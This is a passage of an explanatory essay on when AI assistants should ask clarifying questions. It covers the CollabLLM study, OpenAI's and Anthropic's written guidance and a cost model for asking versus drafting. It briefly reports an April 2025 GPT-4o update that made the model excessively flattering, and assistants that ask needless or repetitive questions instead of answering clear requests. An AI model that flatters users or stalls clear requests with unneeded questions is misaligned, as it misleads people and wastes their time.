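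The researchers then tested the model on a type of task it had not seen in training, answering questions about a passage of text. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. If 30% of the requests an assistant receives were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask for clarification on roughly 35 of every 100 requests, and 19 of those would not need it.

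The best evidence comes from a study in which 201 people each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. People using the version told to ask questions took about 6% longer than those using the original, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user liked its questions for "making you think of things you never thought of". So asking can save time, but only if the questions are good, and telling a model to ask more wasn't enough to make them good.

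This study can't show how CollabLLM would affect someone like the volunteer. Participants answered questions about their topic before they used the assistant, so they had already started to work out what they wanted. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, so nobody could accept a first draft and leave. And the study measured how much people liked the result, not whether it served the purpose they started with.

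The training has a similar limitation. The simulated user has a fixed goal, such as producing a particular article, and keeps it whatever the assistant does. So the assistant can learn to uncover a goal that someone already has, but not to avoid displacing that goal with a draft.

### What developers want their models to do

The companies' written guidance is more cautious about guessing than their assistants were in these tests. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance, the Model Spec, already included a principle about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. According to the list in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, this principle was only a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to clean up a computer desktop. OpenAI wanted assistants to consider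 which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate.

But OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world, as it explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* in March 2026. A poster has few such effects until someone prints it, so an assistant could follow this guidance and still draft one before asking questions.

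On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that receives an ambiguous request should now cover the different interpretations if possible and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with the user if they might not endorse their request on reflection.

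The passages that Mowshowitz quotes come close to the idea of reflective endorsement. OpenAI doesn't want a model to aim for immediate approval, but it also objects to one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her think, but she makes the decision. For the garden, the model would mention that the open-day poster doesn't ask for helpers, rather than quietly turning it into a recruiting poster.

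An assistant may have other evidence about what the volunteer needs. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand people's intentions. If she had complained to the assistant in July that nobody would water the beds, it could make a better guess or ask a better question.

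Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards without reading too much into a request, and should respect their right to make their own decisions. It notes that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude carries out alone. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask while continuing to work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse.

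Models don't always follow this guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI's explanation mentioned changes meant to make better use of user feedback, so this may be another case where rewarding what people like in the moment worked against the written rules.

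OpenAI measures compliance by having an automated grader score a model's reply to a conversation on a scale of 1 to 7. The score can show whether the reply included a question when it should have. But the grader, like the raters in ordinary training, judges only one reply, so the score can't show whether the question helped the user get what she wanted.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether an assistant should ask depends on how often it guesses wrong and how often the user notices. The average cost of drafting first, in minutes of the user's time, is

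cost of drafting = chance of a wrong guess × (share noticed × cost if noticed + share missed × cost if missed)

Take some invented numbers. The assistant misreads 30% of requests. An error costs the user 3 minutes if she notices it and 20 if she doesn't, and answering a question costs 2 minutes but always prevents the error. If users notice 90% of errors, drafting first costs

0.3 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20) = 1.4 minutes

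which is less than the cost of a question. If they notice only half, it costs

0.3 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 20) = 3.5 minutes

and it is better to ask. The two costs are equal when users notice about 78% of errors.

Fixation could weaken the case for drafting first, which assumes that the user will compare the draft with what she wants and correct any mistake. If seeing the open-day poster makes it harder for the volunteer to remember the missing helpers, she is less likely to notice the draft's error. Developers who measure how often users correct drafts could then find few corrections and conclude that the assistant guesses well.

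No one knows how often people notice that a draft has the wrong purpose. The closest figures are from the students who judged AI suggestions for their research proposals. Even those who had to give reasons rejected only 59% of the flawed suggestions, well below 78%. A flaw in a suggestion should also be easier to notice than a missing purpose.

Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how many errors users notice and how big the job is. If users notice 90% of errors, asking is worthwhile only when the assistant would guess wrong more than 43% of the time. If they notice half, the threshold falls to 17%. Suppose an agent builds a whole website before anyone looks at it, so that each error wastes ten times as much time. Even if users notice 90% of errors, drafting first now loses 14 minutes on average, while asking still takes 2.

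A question also has to address the right problem. Asking "What colors would you like?" would waste the volunteer's time if the problem is that nobody has signed up to water the beds. If a question prevents only half of the wrong guesses and users notice half of the remaining errors, asking first takes 3.7 minutes, slightly longer than drafting first.

The assistant could instead draft the poster and add "This assumes you want to advertise an open day." If that line takes 12 seconds to read and raises the share of errors that users notice from 50% to 90%, the user loses 1.6 minutes on average, less than with asking. An experiment would be needed to test whether the line has so large an effect. General warnings about AI didn't make the opinion writers edit more, but this line would show the volunteer exactly what to check.

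### When questions steer or annoy

The form of a question can affect the answer, as it did with the gamblers in Las Vegas, and the calculation doesn't account for this. "Is this for your open day or your harvest sale?" suggests that the poster must be for an event, and the volunteer might pick one without thinking of the helpers. Even "Who do you want to come?" implies that she wants visitors.

An open question such as "What should the poster achieve?" suggests less but is harder to answer, as some people who tried MindSpan found. The calculation doesn't apply to people who need a rough draft before they can say what they want, because their request doesn't yet have a correct reading for the assistant to discover. A question could also push the volunteer into inventing an answer and then feeling she should stick to it.

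People don't ask each other about every ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared human and AI conversations about a task and found that people rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly. Speakers often seemed to leave things vague for brevity, when more detail wouldn't have helped. Some ambiguities caused confusion later and had to be cleared up then. But these were mostly small, such as what "the previous one" referred to. A mistake about the purpose of a whole project usually takes more work to fix.

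Too many questions can also make people stop answering carefully. Wu and colleagues compared a version of their model that was instructed to ask questions with one that was trained to know when to ask. The instructed version was slower and more repetitive, but even the trained version asked some people for information they had already given.

An assistant can reduce this problem by asking only about what a draft won't reveal. It can guess the color and the date and let the volunteer correct them, so a single question is best used to ask about the purpose, though she might still answer "the open day".
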